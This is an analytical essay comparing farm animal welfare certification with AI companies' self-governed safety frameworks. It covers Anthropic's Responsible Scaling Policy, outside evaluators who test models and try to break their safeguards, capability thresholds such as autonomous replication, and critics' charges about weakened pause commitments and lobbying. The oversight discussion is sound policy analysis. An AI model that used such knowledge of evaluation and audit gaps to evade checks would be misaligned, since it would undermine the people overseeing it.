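# What farm animal welfare certification shows about self-governance by AI companies

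## How welfare certification and AI safety frameworks work

Farm animal welfare certification is a private system for checking how producers treat animals raised for meat, eggs and milk. A trade body, charity or company sets requirements, inspectors visit farms or slaughter plants to check compliance, and those that pass may sell under a label. The National Agricultural Library's *Certification Programs* traces voluntary audits in the United States to the lack of federal legislation protecting farm animals. In Britain, where the law sets minimum conditions, the *Report on the Welfare Implications of Farm Assurance Schemes* (2005), by the government's advisory Farm Animal Welfare Council, treated private schemes as a further tier of enforcement in support of the law.

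Companies that build the most capable AI models have made comparable arrangements for themselves. They publish safety frameworks that state which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Some companies also invite third-party evaluation, in which an outside organisation tests a model or reviews the company's safety practices.

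Shoppers cannot tell from an egg how much room the hen had, and chatbot users cannot tell from a conversation whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Both groups rely on reports from the producer or from outsiders the producer has given access.

### Who writes the rules, who checks and who pays

A welfare standard is a written list of requirements for how farm animals live and die. A scheme consists of the standard and its audits, sanctions and label. The scheme owner writes the standard and licenses the label, but often leaves the audits to a certification body, which sends auditors and decides whether a farm or plant passes. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) also assesses the certification bodies. The Farm Animal Welfare Council described UKAS as monitoring each body yearly and reassessing it every four years.

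Red Tractor, whose mark appears on much British food, uses this full arrangement. Four certification bodies employ the assessors, according to Red Tractor's *About assessments*. An assessor may not make more than three routine visits in a row to the same site, or visit a farm where they have relatives or past business dealings.

Audits also differ in how independent the auditor is of the firm. In a first-party audit, the firm checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or contractor checks it, and in a third-party audit, an organisation independent of both does. Ohio State University Extension, which advises farmers, gives the farm's feed representative and regular vet as examples of second-party evaluators, and describes third-party evaluators as having no financial tie to the farm. Taken literally, that description would exclude many audits that are called third-party, because farms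 often pay for them.

Some schemes publish their fees. RSPCA Assured's *Fees* lists an annual charge of £504.20 for a farm with 24,000 laying hens to belong to the labelling scheme of the RSPCA, a British animal charity. That is about two pence a hen, and it covers the cost of assessments. The packers who sell the eggs also pay a licence fee of 5 pence per 30 dozen. If each hen laid 300 eggs a year and packers sold them all under the label, the licence fee would bring in about £1,000 a year, twice what the farm pays. Red Tractor's *Fee Structure @ 01 April 2026* (2026) lists an annual fee of £78 for a pig farm. Critics worry more about who makes these payments than about their size. They use the term "auditor capture" for cases where an auditor or scheme comes to serve the firms it checks, usually because those firms pay it, govern it or control its access.

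### A year on an egg farm

An American company with a single farm of caged white hens might seek certification from United Egg Producers, the egg farmers' trade body. The body's programme covers more than 90 percent of US eggs, as Strickland (2026) reported in the trade paper *Poultry Times*. The rules are in its *2025 Cage Housing UEP Animal Welfare Guidelines for U.S. Egg Laying Flocks* (2024). A scientific committee develops them, with support from a committee of producers and the trade body's board.

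To join, the company files an application, passes an audit of every barn and pays its fees, including one for public relations. The guidelines require at least 67 square inches (432 square centimetres) of usable space for each white hen, about seven-tenths of a sheet of letter paper, and 76 for each brown hen, which is larger. They also cite research finding that welfare falls significantly when space drops below a range of 67 to 86 square inches, so the minimum for white hens is at the bottom of that range. Each hen must also be able to stand upright and have an inch of feed trough.

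Workers check the flock at least daily and track deaths and injuries. A vet reviews the health plan. Every quarter the company files a compliance report with the scheme.

Once in the calendar year an auditor comes, with seven days' notice. The auditor works for one of three organisations that United Egg Producers has approved: two private firms, FACTA and Validus, or the Agricultural Marketing Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture. The farm passes with 90 percent of the points. Some failings sink the audit whatever the score:

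- too little space per hen
- backfilling, which means putting new birds into cages where others have died
- mixing uncertified eggs with certified ones
- withdrawing feed to force hens to moult and start laying again
- wilful abuse or neglect

If the farm scores 86 percent, it fails and has 30 days to fix the problems. It then calls the auditor back and pays for a second visit, which covers only the areas where it lost points. If it fails again, one trade body employee and two other people who are not producers decide whether it keeps its certificate and what it must do to regain good standing.

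A farm in good standing can put the certification logo on its cartons. The carton doesn't show the audit score, and United Egg Producers may not share a copy of the audit without the producer's written approval. It tells customers who want a copy to ask the producer. A shopper can see that the company passed, but would have to look up the guidelines to learn that they allow cages. Critics call marketing "humanewashing" when it suggests better animal welfare than the product's conditions justify. Whether the term applies to this carton depends on what people take "certified" to mean.

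### What the auditor measures

Resource measures record what animals are given, such as floor space and feed troughs, while outcome measures record the animals' own state, such as lameness, feather loss or failed stunning at slaughter. Resource measures are quicker and easier to agree on, but the Farm Animal Welfare Council noted that an auditor with a tick-box list of them could often finish without observing the animals at all. The Council held that nobody can confirm welfare without inspecting the animals.

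*Private Animal Welfare Standards* (Lundmark, Berg and Röcklinsberg, 2018) reports that on dairy farms in western Sweden, the fault government inspectors found most often was dirty cattle, while the most common welfare fault under Arlagården, a private dairy standard, was dirty cowsheds. The researchers suggest that Arlagården's focus on food hygiene explains the difference. They also found rules worded so loosely that inspectors had to decide what counted as compliance. One rule requires "enough straw" and another "generous amounts of litter", and a farmer subject to both can't tell whether they require the same thing.

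Paperwork is another category, and a weak one. *Practical Application of the Five Domains Animal Welfare Framework*, written by a welfare auditor who has seen many falsified records, calls them very common and advises buyers to rely most on what an auditor can see directly.

Outcome measures still need a limit, which someone has to choose. The US dairy industry's limits are in the National Dairy FARM Program's *FARM Animal Care Version 5*, in force until the end of 2027. Up to 15 percent of the milking herd may be moderately lame (a locomotion score of 2), and up to 5 percent may be severely lame (a score of 3). A farm with 1,000 milking cows could therefore meet both benchmarks with 200 lame cows.

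Notice periods matter here too, because they give farmers time to prepare. Ohio State University Extension advises farmers to score their own animals before an audit and notes that this is a good time to move a very thin or severely lame animal into a hospital pen. The move may well be good for the cow, but it also changes what an auditor sees in the main barn.

### Three kinds of scheme

**Trade-body schemes** cover most of an industry. The dairy programme, FARM, belongs to the National Milk Producers Federation. The National Dairy FARM Program's *What is FARM Animal Care?* reports that the programme covers 98 percent of the US milk supply, mostly because cooperatives and processors sign up on behalf of their farmers. Second-party evaluators visit each farm at least once every three years. The Innovation Center for U.S. Dairy's *Animal Care* counted more than 450 of these evaluators and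 90,000 visits between 2009 and June 2025. Third-party verifiers then revisit a random sample of farms, mainly to check whether the evaluators apply the rules consistently. Farms know about every visit in advance, and those in the sample get at least 60 days' notice.

FARM's deadlines depend on the fault. A farm that routinely docks cows' tails must stop at once. Farms have up to nine months to correct their handling of calves and up to three years to bring lameness within the limits, though a farm's cooperative may set a shorter period. If a farm misses a deadline, buyers in the programme typically have to stop taking its milk after another 60 days.

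Red Tractor acts faster. Its *Sanctions* gives farms 28 days to correct an ordinary fault, allows immediate suspension for a major breach of a key standard, and provides for withdrawal of the certificate after more than three months of suspension. Farms with poor records get extra visits, some of them unannounced. Red Tractor's *Risk-based approach to assessments* picks those farms by weighting each standard by the risk to the scheme's reputation, with standards on animal handling weighted above those on documents.

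Farmers often have to join trade-body schemes in practice, although the law doesn't require it. When the Farm Animal Welfare Council surveyed British livestock farmers, a very large share of scheme members said they had no option but to join because their buyers required it. Near-universal membership also makes a scheme's results hard to study. FARM covers 98 percent of milk, so hardly any farms remain outside it for comparison.

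**Charity-linked schemes** aim to mark some products as better than the rest. Members of the RSPCA's scheme must meet 760 separate standards on average, according to RSPCA Assured's *Assessments*. They get one full visit a year and may also get a surprise check. The scheme's own assessors make the visits, and a separate certification body reads their reports and issues the certificates. A farm that falls short has 28 days to send proof that it has corrected the problem. According to Winspear's *Your RSPCA Assured assessment*, this can be a photo, an invoice or a vet's note. The farm's report is confidential.

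Global Animal Partnership, an American non-profit organisation, grades farms from Step 1 to Step 5+. Outside companies carry out the audits and make the certification decisions, but the ASPCA's *Farm Animal Welfare Certification Guide* (2017) notes that the Partnership itself must evaluate every request to depart from its standards. Inspectors come every 15 months, so over several years they see the animals in every season, as an auditor points out in Whole Foods Market's *Inside the 5-Step Inspection Process*.

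Researchers can compare farms in these schemes with farms outside them, but the farms that join may have had better welfare to begin with. Earlier research that Lundmark and colleagues cite found that farmers joined welfare-focused schemes mainly because of ethical concerns and the chance to improve welfare. Farmers in voluntary schemes generally joined mainly for better payment and market access.

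**Buyers' audits** don't require a label. McDonald's *Animal Health & Welfare* describes a standard for each kind of meat and recurring independent audits of slaughterhouses. These count as second-party audits here because the customer orders them, even when an outside firm does the work. The penalty for failing is commercial, since suppliers may buy meat only from plants that meet the audit criteria and appear on an approved list, according to McDonald's Japan's *McDonald's Sustainability Report 2025* (2025). Large American buyers began such audits in 1999. *Methods to Prevent Future Severe Animal Welfare Problems Caused by COVID-19*, whose author helped develop some of the first, credits them with big improvements in handling and stunning. This kind of evidence compares the same plants before and after audits began, so it avoids the bias that can arise from comparing plants that chose to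 join a scheme with plants that didn't.

### What an AI company does

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has described how its members put their frameworks into practice. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. A typical threshold is the ability to give substantial help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

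Before a release, the company's own staff test whether the model has crossed a threshold. They cannot let someone try to build a weapon, so they test the model on the steps that experts consider bottlenecks, for instance with questions about laboratory protocols. If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, tests whether they work and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Crossing the threshold is therefore not a failure in the way that failing an audit is for a farm. The company's judgement depends on how it plans to deploy the model and on what the Forum calls the broader risk landscape, with no fixed cutoff like the egg farm's 90 percent.

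Outside evaluators can take part at either stage, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three jobs they might do. In confirmation, they check the company's own work, for example by rerunning tests, asking whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make weapons or just textbook knowledge, or reviewing the argument that the test results support release. In robustness work, they use their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the company lacks.

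Confirmation is closest to a welfare audit, because the evaluator checks the company against requirements already written down. Robustness work has no real equivalent in the farm schemes, where the auditor works from the scheme's checklist. In supplementation, the evaluator is closer to a contractor and hardly checks the company at all. A statement that outside experts tested a model could therefore refer to any of these three kinds of work.

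The company decides when outside evaluators come in and how deeply they can investigate. The Frontier Model Forum says their work can complement internal processes but not replace them, and acknowledges that technical standards are lacking and few organisations can do the work. Its account covers practices that members have "used or considered", so it does not show how often any one company follows them. A newer role is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who has ongoing access inside a company, similar to an employee's.

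When it releases a model, the company usually publishes a model report, often called a "system card", that describes the tests, their results and the safeguards. The table pairs the parts of this process with the parts of a welfare scheme by function. These pairings do not come from the Forum.

| Part | Welfare scheme | AI company | Is there an AI counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Welfare standard that many farms share | Safety framework that each company writes for itself | Partly: no common standard |
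| Self-check | Farmer's own assessment | Internal tests of capabilities and safeguards | Yes, and it is the main check |
| Outside check | Audit on a set cycle, from yearly to every three years | Third-party evaluation when the company chooses | Partly: no set cycle |
| Check on the checkers | Accreditation body such as UKAS | None | Missing |
| Payment | Membership fees and licence fees on sales | Terms between each company and its evaluators | Partly: no common fee scale |
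| Pass mark | Score or list of requirements from the scheme owner | Company's judgement that remaining risk is acceptable | Missing: no outside pass mark |
| After a failure | Deadline, new audit, suspension, loss of buyers | More safeguards or a delayed release, as the company decides | Missing: no certificate to suspend |
| Public result | Label, while the audit report often stays private | Model report | Partly: more detail, but no label |

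People in the effective altruism movement, which supports work on both animal welfare and AI safety, have drawn lessons for AI safety from animal welfare campaigns rather than audits. They argued that AI safety lacked groups like the animal charities that had won cage-free pledges from large food companies by combining friendly negotiation with public pressure. A former campaigner at The Humane League, an animal charity, was concerned that a food company can work out what cage-free eggs will cost it, while an AI company that falls behind its rivals may face losses with no obvious limit. On reflection, the campaigner became less sure that this was a problem, reasoning that in a close race even a small disruption gives a company a reason to settle.

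The same campaigner also wanted a trusted "meta-certifier" to approve methods of testing AI models, a role similar to accreditation in the table. Companies could then commit to tests that nobody had yet designed, much as food companies had promised to switch to whatever slower-growing chicken breeds a certifier later approved.

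## The view that voluntary schemes bring real, partial progress

Lewis Bollard defended welfare schemes in "In defense of the certifiers", an essay for the farm animal newsletter of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He was replying to other animal advocates, including Animal Rising, a British animal rights group that had attacked the RSPCA over its RSPCA Assured scheme, and PETA, which had attacked the ASPCA and the Humane Society of the United States over their work with Global Animal Partnership. The critics argued that the labels mislead shoppers, that the schemes fail to stop cruelty, and that a charity's involvement makes eating meat look respectable.

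Bollard discloses that he used to work at the Humane Society, and that Open Philanthropy has funded the Humane Society, the RSPCA and both schemes, but neither Animal Rising nor PETA. A co-director of Animal Rising read a draft and still disagreed with several key points.

Bollard concedes that most shoppers probably think the labels mean more than they do, which is the complaint behind the term "humanewashing". He also calls RSPCA Assured's claim to exclude factory farming "a stretch", because most of the meat it certifies comes from indoor farms that look a lot like factory farms.

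### Less cruelty, if not none

Bollard judges a scheme by whether it reduces cruelty, and doesn't expect it to end cruelty. RSPCA Assured and Global Animal Partnership both ban battery cages for hens and gestation crates, the narrow stalls that hold pregnant sows. None of the recent investigations he had seen found these cages or crates on a certified farm. RSPCA Assured farms have stopped using the fastest-growing chicken breeds, and Global Animal Partnership farms are due to do the same by 2030.

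He accepts that undercover investigators found many farms breaking other rules, including those on care for sick animals. He would fix this with more certification, backed by more unannounced audits, more cameras and eventually AI tools that monitor every barn continuously.

The bans are the safer part of his claim, since an auditor can see at once whether a shed has cages but will find it much harder to tell whether workers looked after sick hens in the months between visits. Even the bans count as progress only if certified farms treat animals better than they would without the scheme. British law already forbids barren battery cages and gestation crates, so a British scheme improves on the law only where it goes further, such as by excluding the larger "enriched" cages that remain legal.

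### Farms that can leave

Critics could reply that the schemes should demand more. Bollard says both are raising their standards, but warns against moving too quickly. Stricter rules cost more to meet, so he expects that prices would rise and that farmers and shoppers would switch to weaker schemes, such as American Humane Certified in the United States and Red Tractor in Britain, leaving animals worse off overall. He would put the pressure on retailers instead. Once supermarkets stop selling caged eggs, as most British ones have, a stricter scheme no longer risks losing farmers and shoppers to a rival that allows cages.

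A stricter standard can do net harm if too many farms leave the scheme because of it. Two animal charities scored British schemes in 2012. For pigs, the RSPCA's scheme got 58 points out of 100 and Red Tractor got 27, according to Jones and Pawlinger (2017), in *Voluntary Standards and Their Impact on National Laws and International Initiatives*. Suppose the RSPCA's scheme tightened its standard and raised its score to 68. If the points measured welfare exactly, which they don't, each pig on a farm that stayed would gain 10 points, and each pig on a farm that moved to Red Tractor would lose 31. The stricter standard would then do net harm if more than 10/41 of the pigs, or about 24 percent, were on farms that moved. If the gap between the two schemes were wider, a smaller share would be enough.

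For cattle and sheep, the gap may be growing. Red Tractor proposed cutting its beef and lamb requirements by a third and its dairy requirements by a quarter, according to FarmingUK's *Red Tractor proposes one-third cut to Beef & Lamb requirements* (2026). A month later it had revised the standards (Carrington, 2026, *Red Tractor revises beef and lamb standards to shorten audits*). Part of the aim was to remove duplication, so fewer rules do not necessarily mean weaker protection.

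Bollard's warning therefore holds only if farms can switch schemes without losing their buyers, and enough of them do. Jones and Pawlinger describe a mixed record. American Humane's scheme started with standards almost identical to the RSPCA's and later lowered them significantly, for instance by allowing cages for hens. By 2015 it covered more than a billion animals, compared with 290 million for Global Animal Partnership. But the RSPCA kept raising its standards over the same period, and its scheme still covered 31 percent of British pigs in 2013.

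### Private rules that become law

Bollard also argues that voluntary standards can form the basis of later laws. His example, which he covers in one sentence, is HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), a food safety system in which a company identifies the steps where contamination could occur and monitors them. Companies first used it voluntarily, and it later became part of American and EU regulations. Food safety may be an easier case than animal welfare, because the people who eat contaminated food can demand a law themselves.

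Jones and Pawlinger, who work for the Animal Welfare Institute, a charity that created a scheme of its own, give examples from farming:

- In 2011 Oregon passed a law giving egg producers until 2026 to meet standards equivalent to American Humane's for enriched cages. Washington adopted the same scheme's cage standards that year.
- An undercover investigation at a Californian slaughterhouse in 2008 led to a record meat recall. The federal agency that buys meat for school lunches then set handling standards for its suppliers, based on guidelines from the meat industry's trade body.
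- Four Canadian provinces refer to the country's voluntary codes of practice in their animal protection laws or regulations. Inspectors there can cite the codes in court as acceptable practice.

In all three, governments used rules that private or voluntary bodies had already written. But Oregon and Washington used the rules of the scheme that Bollard considers much weaker than Global Animal Partnership, so a low standard can become law too. Voluntary commitments also do not always come before laws. Jones and Pawlinger count six American states that restricted gestation crates after Smithfield Foods, the largest US pork producer, promised in 2007 to phase them out, but Arizona and Florida had outlawed the crates before that promise.

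A voluntary standard contributes to a later law only if lawmakers acted sooner, or more strictly, because the standard existed. Jones and Pawlinger think trade bodies write guidelines mainly to forestall government intervention, and where that works, a voluntary standard delays the law.

### If the charities leave

The critics want the charities out of certification altogether, and PETA UK's *Tell the RSPCA to End Support for Factory Farming!* continues that campaign. Bollard predicts that without the RSPCA, RSPCA Assured would fold and its farms would move to Red Tractor, and that without the two American charities, Whole Foods and big producers would have more control over Global Animal Partnership. He has some sympathy for a narrower complaint, about the RSPCA's name appearing on meat. He thinks a name like Freedom Food, which the scheme used to have, would avoid lending the charity's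 reputation to a controversial product.

When the Open Philanthropy essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader proposed spinning the scheme out of the RSPCA under a new brand. Another answered that without the RSPCA's brand, shoppers would be less willing to pay extra and supermarkets less keen to stock the products. If so, the money for higher standards depends on the same RSPCA name that critics object to. A third reader questioned Bollard's prediction, because charities that left the scheme could put their effort into persuading shoppers to buy plant-based food. Staying would then be justified only if the scheme did more good than that campaign.

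Bollard is right only if the charities are getting stricter rules than producers and retailers would choose without them. If a charity left a scheme, that would provide good evidence, because researchers could compare the standards before and after.

### Why AI companies want to write their own rules

AI companies make some similar arguments for their own frameworks, though Bollard doesn't discuss those frameworks and the companies don't mention farms. When it released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had wanted the policy to act as a "forcing function" inside the company, making important safeguards a requirement for launching new models. It says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for content related to chemical and biological weapons. Like Bollard in the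 first argument, Anthropic claims improvement without claiming that the problem is solved. Its argument also depends on a similar comparison, because it holds only if the policy led Anthropic to build safeguards that it wouldn't have built anyway for other reasons, such as avoiding bad publicity.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), "internal teams possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". With so few qualified outsiders and no technical standards, this is a good reason for a company's own staff to run tests. It is a weaker reason for the company to decide what counts as a pass, since the staff who know the most about a model may still have an interest in releasing it. Leaving both jobs to the company would be justified only if outsiders could not learn enough even with good access, and if staff reported bad results even when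 this delayed a launch.

Anthropic wrote some of its policy's rules too early. Earlier versions listed the controls that more capable models would need, but in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company writes that for future models "providing a specific list of controls is overly rigid". According to the policy's changelog, the first version required a full round of testing every three months. Anthropic found that this led teams to test often at the expense of testing well, so it changed the interval to six months. It had also set a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation that would trigger stricter safeguards. It later decided that reaching this level didn't call for those safeguards, and made the threshold a prompt for further testing instead.

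OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a related reason for revision. Advances in reasoning had let the company release better models more often, so it needed tests that could keep up.

A law would have been harder to correct. The law professor Nicole Negowetti made a similar argument about farms in an article that The Regulatory Review summarised. She argued that federal welfare rules would respond less flexibly to public concerns than third-party certification, and that lobbying would weaken them. She still wanted the US Department of Agriculture to verify that producers met the standards.

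The case for flexibility holds if companies change their rules because they have learned something about the risk. Both of the Anthropic changes described above also made compliance easier, so they alone don't show that this was the reason. But the same update added to the company's obligations by setting a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development. A long run of changes that mostly reduced a company's obligations would count against the argument.

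**Companies can copy each other's commitments.** On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) writes that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". OpenAI similarly promises to "share our learnings so that society can make well-informed choices". OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for which risks to track. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum later counted 12 major developers that had published one. Copying a published framework is easy, though, and the argument holds only if rivals copy the safeguards too. Anthropic reports that some companies have added classifiers similar to its own.

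Anthropic also says that the principles behind such frameworks informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, likewise describes company frameworks as a foundation for all three. Anthropic describes these measures as requiring developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. That leaves companies much more freedom than Oregon's egg law, which referred to one scheme's cage standards. OpenAI (2026) notes that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, and the company remains free to drop those practices.

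Anthropic also hoped that when a model reached a dangerous capability, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly didn't happen. Anthropic now reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It adds that government action on AI safety has been slow.

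Anthropic's previous policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. In version 3.4 of the policy, it argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research, a point that resembles Bollard's warning about charities giving up their influence.

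Some of Anthropic's commitments therefore depend on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, again delaying if necessary. Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and expects that it often won't have enough information to tell.

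The argument depends on the assumption that rivals would keep going if one company paused, and that their protections would be weaker. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also says in the policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties, rather than the companies themselves, to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough.

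## The view that self-certification protects an industry from stronger rules

Farm Forward, an American animal protection group, helped run Global Animal Partnership for more than a decade. Three of its staff served on the board, and the group put more than 1,000 staff hours into certification. After resigning, it turned against certification as a whole. Farm Forward's *The Dirt on Humanewashing* (2020) covers the best-known American labels, including some that animal charities helped design, and argues that they do more to preserve factory farming than to change it.

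### From a seal on the package to less pressure for reform

Farm Forward argues that a scheme puts its seal on practices that are already common, or only slightly better. Shoppers who care about animals see the seal, believe they have bought something much better, and feel less need to demand change, so the pressure for reform falls. The group compares United Egg Producers' label to one that 90 percent of cigarette makers might create to certify their own cigarettes as safer.

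Egg sales are part of the evidence. According to Nielsen figures that Farm Forward cites, sales of eggs with loosely defined claims such as "all natural" fell by 20 percent between 2016 and 2018, while sales of welfare-certified eggs rose by 57 percent. Farm Forward thinks certification replaced vaguer claims as a marketing tool once those claims stopped working. But sales would also have shifted this way if shoppers had learned which labels were backed by real standards.

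Mountaire, the sixth-largest American poultry producer, applied for the trademark of One Health Certified, a label that covers animal welfare, antibiotics and the environment. Mountaire's director of technical marketing said in a 2020 webinar that a label should "reduce consumer concerns with buying your product", according to Government Accountability Project's *Are Some Animal Welfare Labels ‘Humanewashing’?* He was talking about selling chicken, but Farm Forward argues that reassured shoppers also demand less as citizens.

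Farm Forward also describes a "halo effect", in which a brand's best farms improve the image of everything else it sells. Global Animal Partnership lets sellers use a general "Animal Welfare Certified" label with no step number. Shoppers can't tell from this label which step the meat came from, so meat from the lowest step can benefit from the reputation of the highest. The Partnership's executive director, Anne Malleau, said the general label was for sellers who might run short and have to buy from a lower step, so that they wouldn't have to change their packaging.

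Farm Forward's years on the board give its criticism more weight, because it was also criticising its own past work and had seen how schemes and companies negotiate. It writes that most large meat companies employ professionals to deal with animal groups, and that less experienced negotiators are often fooled. Companies also choose whether to print a scheme's mark on their packages, which makes it hard for the scheme to demand much more than the companies want to give. But board members learn far more about these negotiations than about what shoppers or lawmakers would have done without the label. Farm Forward also has a reason to show that it was right to leave.

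### The charity's name on the meat

PETA and Animal Rising, whose attacks on charity-backed schemes prompted Bollard's essay, make a separate argument that these schemes lend legitimacy to eating animals. A shopper who sees the RSPCA's name on a pack of bacon may conclude that an organisation devoted to protecting animals sees nothing wrong with eating pigs. This objection would apply even if the label were completely accurate and the pigs lived much better than most. Raising the standard might strengthen the objection, since the meat would look more respectable.

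Farm Forward shares some of this worry because it felt that its seat on the board implied an endorsement. But it also says that good certification is possible in theory, and its main complaint would disappear if labels matched what shoppers expect.

The argument from legitimacy is about what people eat, so a test of it would measure whether people buy more meat, or feel easier about buying it, when a charity has approved it. The charity's name could also have the opposite effect by reminding shoppers that the meat was once an animal.

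### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics claim that labels mislead, that schemes fail to improve conditions and that schemes delay laws. Any one of these claims can be true without the others, but critics often don't distinguish between them.

The lawsuits against Diestel, a Californian turkey company, show how a label could mislead shoppers about which farm their turkey came from, even if the bird had lived better than most. Diestel was the first turkey producer to reach Global Animal Partnership's top step, but plaintiffs in a class action alleged that more than 99 percent of its birds fell short of that step and that most came from farms much like the industry standard. In an earlier case, however, a judge had found that the company gave its turkeys a level of care that "the vast majority of turkey producers never attain". Diestel says it clearly labels birds below the top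 step with their step rating.

Farm Forward accepts that animals in the Partnership's scheme probably suffered less. The ASPCA, which endorses the Partnership's Step 2 and above, replied that attacking the few farmers who are improving rejects progress because it falls short of the ideal. Farm Forward's executive director, Andrew deCoriolis, told the same reporters that "the marginally better is being entrenched". The two groups disagree less about how certified animals live today than about how the labels affect later reforms.

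A scheme that improves conditions can still do harm overall if it delays a law for long enough. Suppose a law would pass in ten years without the scheme, and the scheme gives animals a third of the law's benefit straight away. The animals gain that third for ten years. After that, they lose the other two-thirds for each year the law is delayed, so a delay of more than five years would outweigh the gain. Bollard's evidence that certified farms have no battery cages doesn't show whether a scheme does harm overall, because that depends on when a law would have passed without the scheme.

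### Whether schemes delay laws

The most direct evidence comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reports experiments that gave voters, environmental activists and government officials information about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulations, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra explained that firms may go beyond existing rules to reduce support for tougher ones.

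If this result carries over to farming, trade-body schemes should delay laws the most, because they cover nearly all of an industry. Charity-linked schemes cover a much smaller share of their markets, so the experiments give little support to Farm Forward's complaint about Global Animal Partnership, at least with regard to laws.

The experiments measured what people said they wanted, which may not predict whether a bill passes. Publicity about a voluntary change could also raise support for a law. For instance, news that companies are giving up cages might convince people that cages are a problem. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that scholars had rarely asked whether private rules change what voters want, and treats the work by Malhotra and colleagues as an exception.

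In the economic model from *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility that companies will regulate themselves also leads to delays, but it saves administrative costs. A society might accept a short delay in exchange for the savings, so the length of the delay matters here too.

For farms, the evidence is mostly circumstantial. Hatcheries kill male chicks from egg-laying breeds because they will never lay eggs. United Egg Producers pledged to end the practice in the United States by 2020 and missed the deadline. By then, France and Germany had committed to banning it by the end of 2021. This is consistent with the view that a voluntary pledge can take the place of a law, but the evidence would be much stronger if American lawmakers had been preparing a ban and dropped it because of the pledge.

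The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Sullivan, in *Empowering Market Regulation of Agricultural Animal Welfare Through Product Labeling*, writes that many Western nations regulate farm animal welfare directly, while the United States tends to rely on shoppers' choices. Labels may have reduced the demand for American laws, or they may have spread because there were so few. The National Agricultural Library's history of voluntary audits supports the second explanation, and Britain has had both welfare laws and certification schemes.

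Mata and Marques (2026), in *Animal Welfare Washing in Agriculture Supply Chains*, agree with Farm Forward that labels that don't reflect the animals' real state weaken the incentive for policy reform. Their essay is conceptual and has no new data. Jones and Pawlinger think trade bodies write guidelines to forestall government regulation, but that motive doesn't show that the guidelines worked. A lobbyist telling lawmakers that a bill was unnecessary because farms already passed the industry's own audits would be much more direct evidence. Farm Forward doesn't name any bill that a label helped to defeat.

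### The charge against Anthropic

An AI company's reputation for safety can reassure people much as a welfare label does. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

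According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center gave three reasons. The first was that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but presents it to investors as a core advantage. The second was that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The third was that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

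The statement doesn't mention farms, but its charges resemble the three claims about welfare labels. The charges are that the branding misleads, the weaker pledges mean less protection, and the lobbying holds back stronger rules. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes a related complaint in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Khlaaf says Anthropic's policy always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current chatbots, and refers to a "veneer of safety" in the company's marketing.

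The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. This mix makes the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's campaign. But the two sides may have signed for opposite reasons, and some signers lead other AI companies. Farm Forward could draw on what it had seen in the boardroom. The charges against Anthropic concern its published policy, its pitch to investors and its lobbying, so outsiders can check at least some of them.

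### A weak law as protection from a strong one

The lobbying charge followed a dispute over a draft federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Politico* published the leaked draft in October 2026, and Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it could forestall stronger regulation. The draft would override state laws on the most advanced AI, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. To block a dangerous model, the US Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

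The draft would require outside evaluators to assess companies, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim also liked parts of the draft, including its rules on company security, and noted that a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, treated state laws in much the same way at the time.

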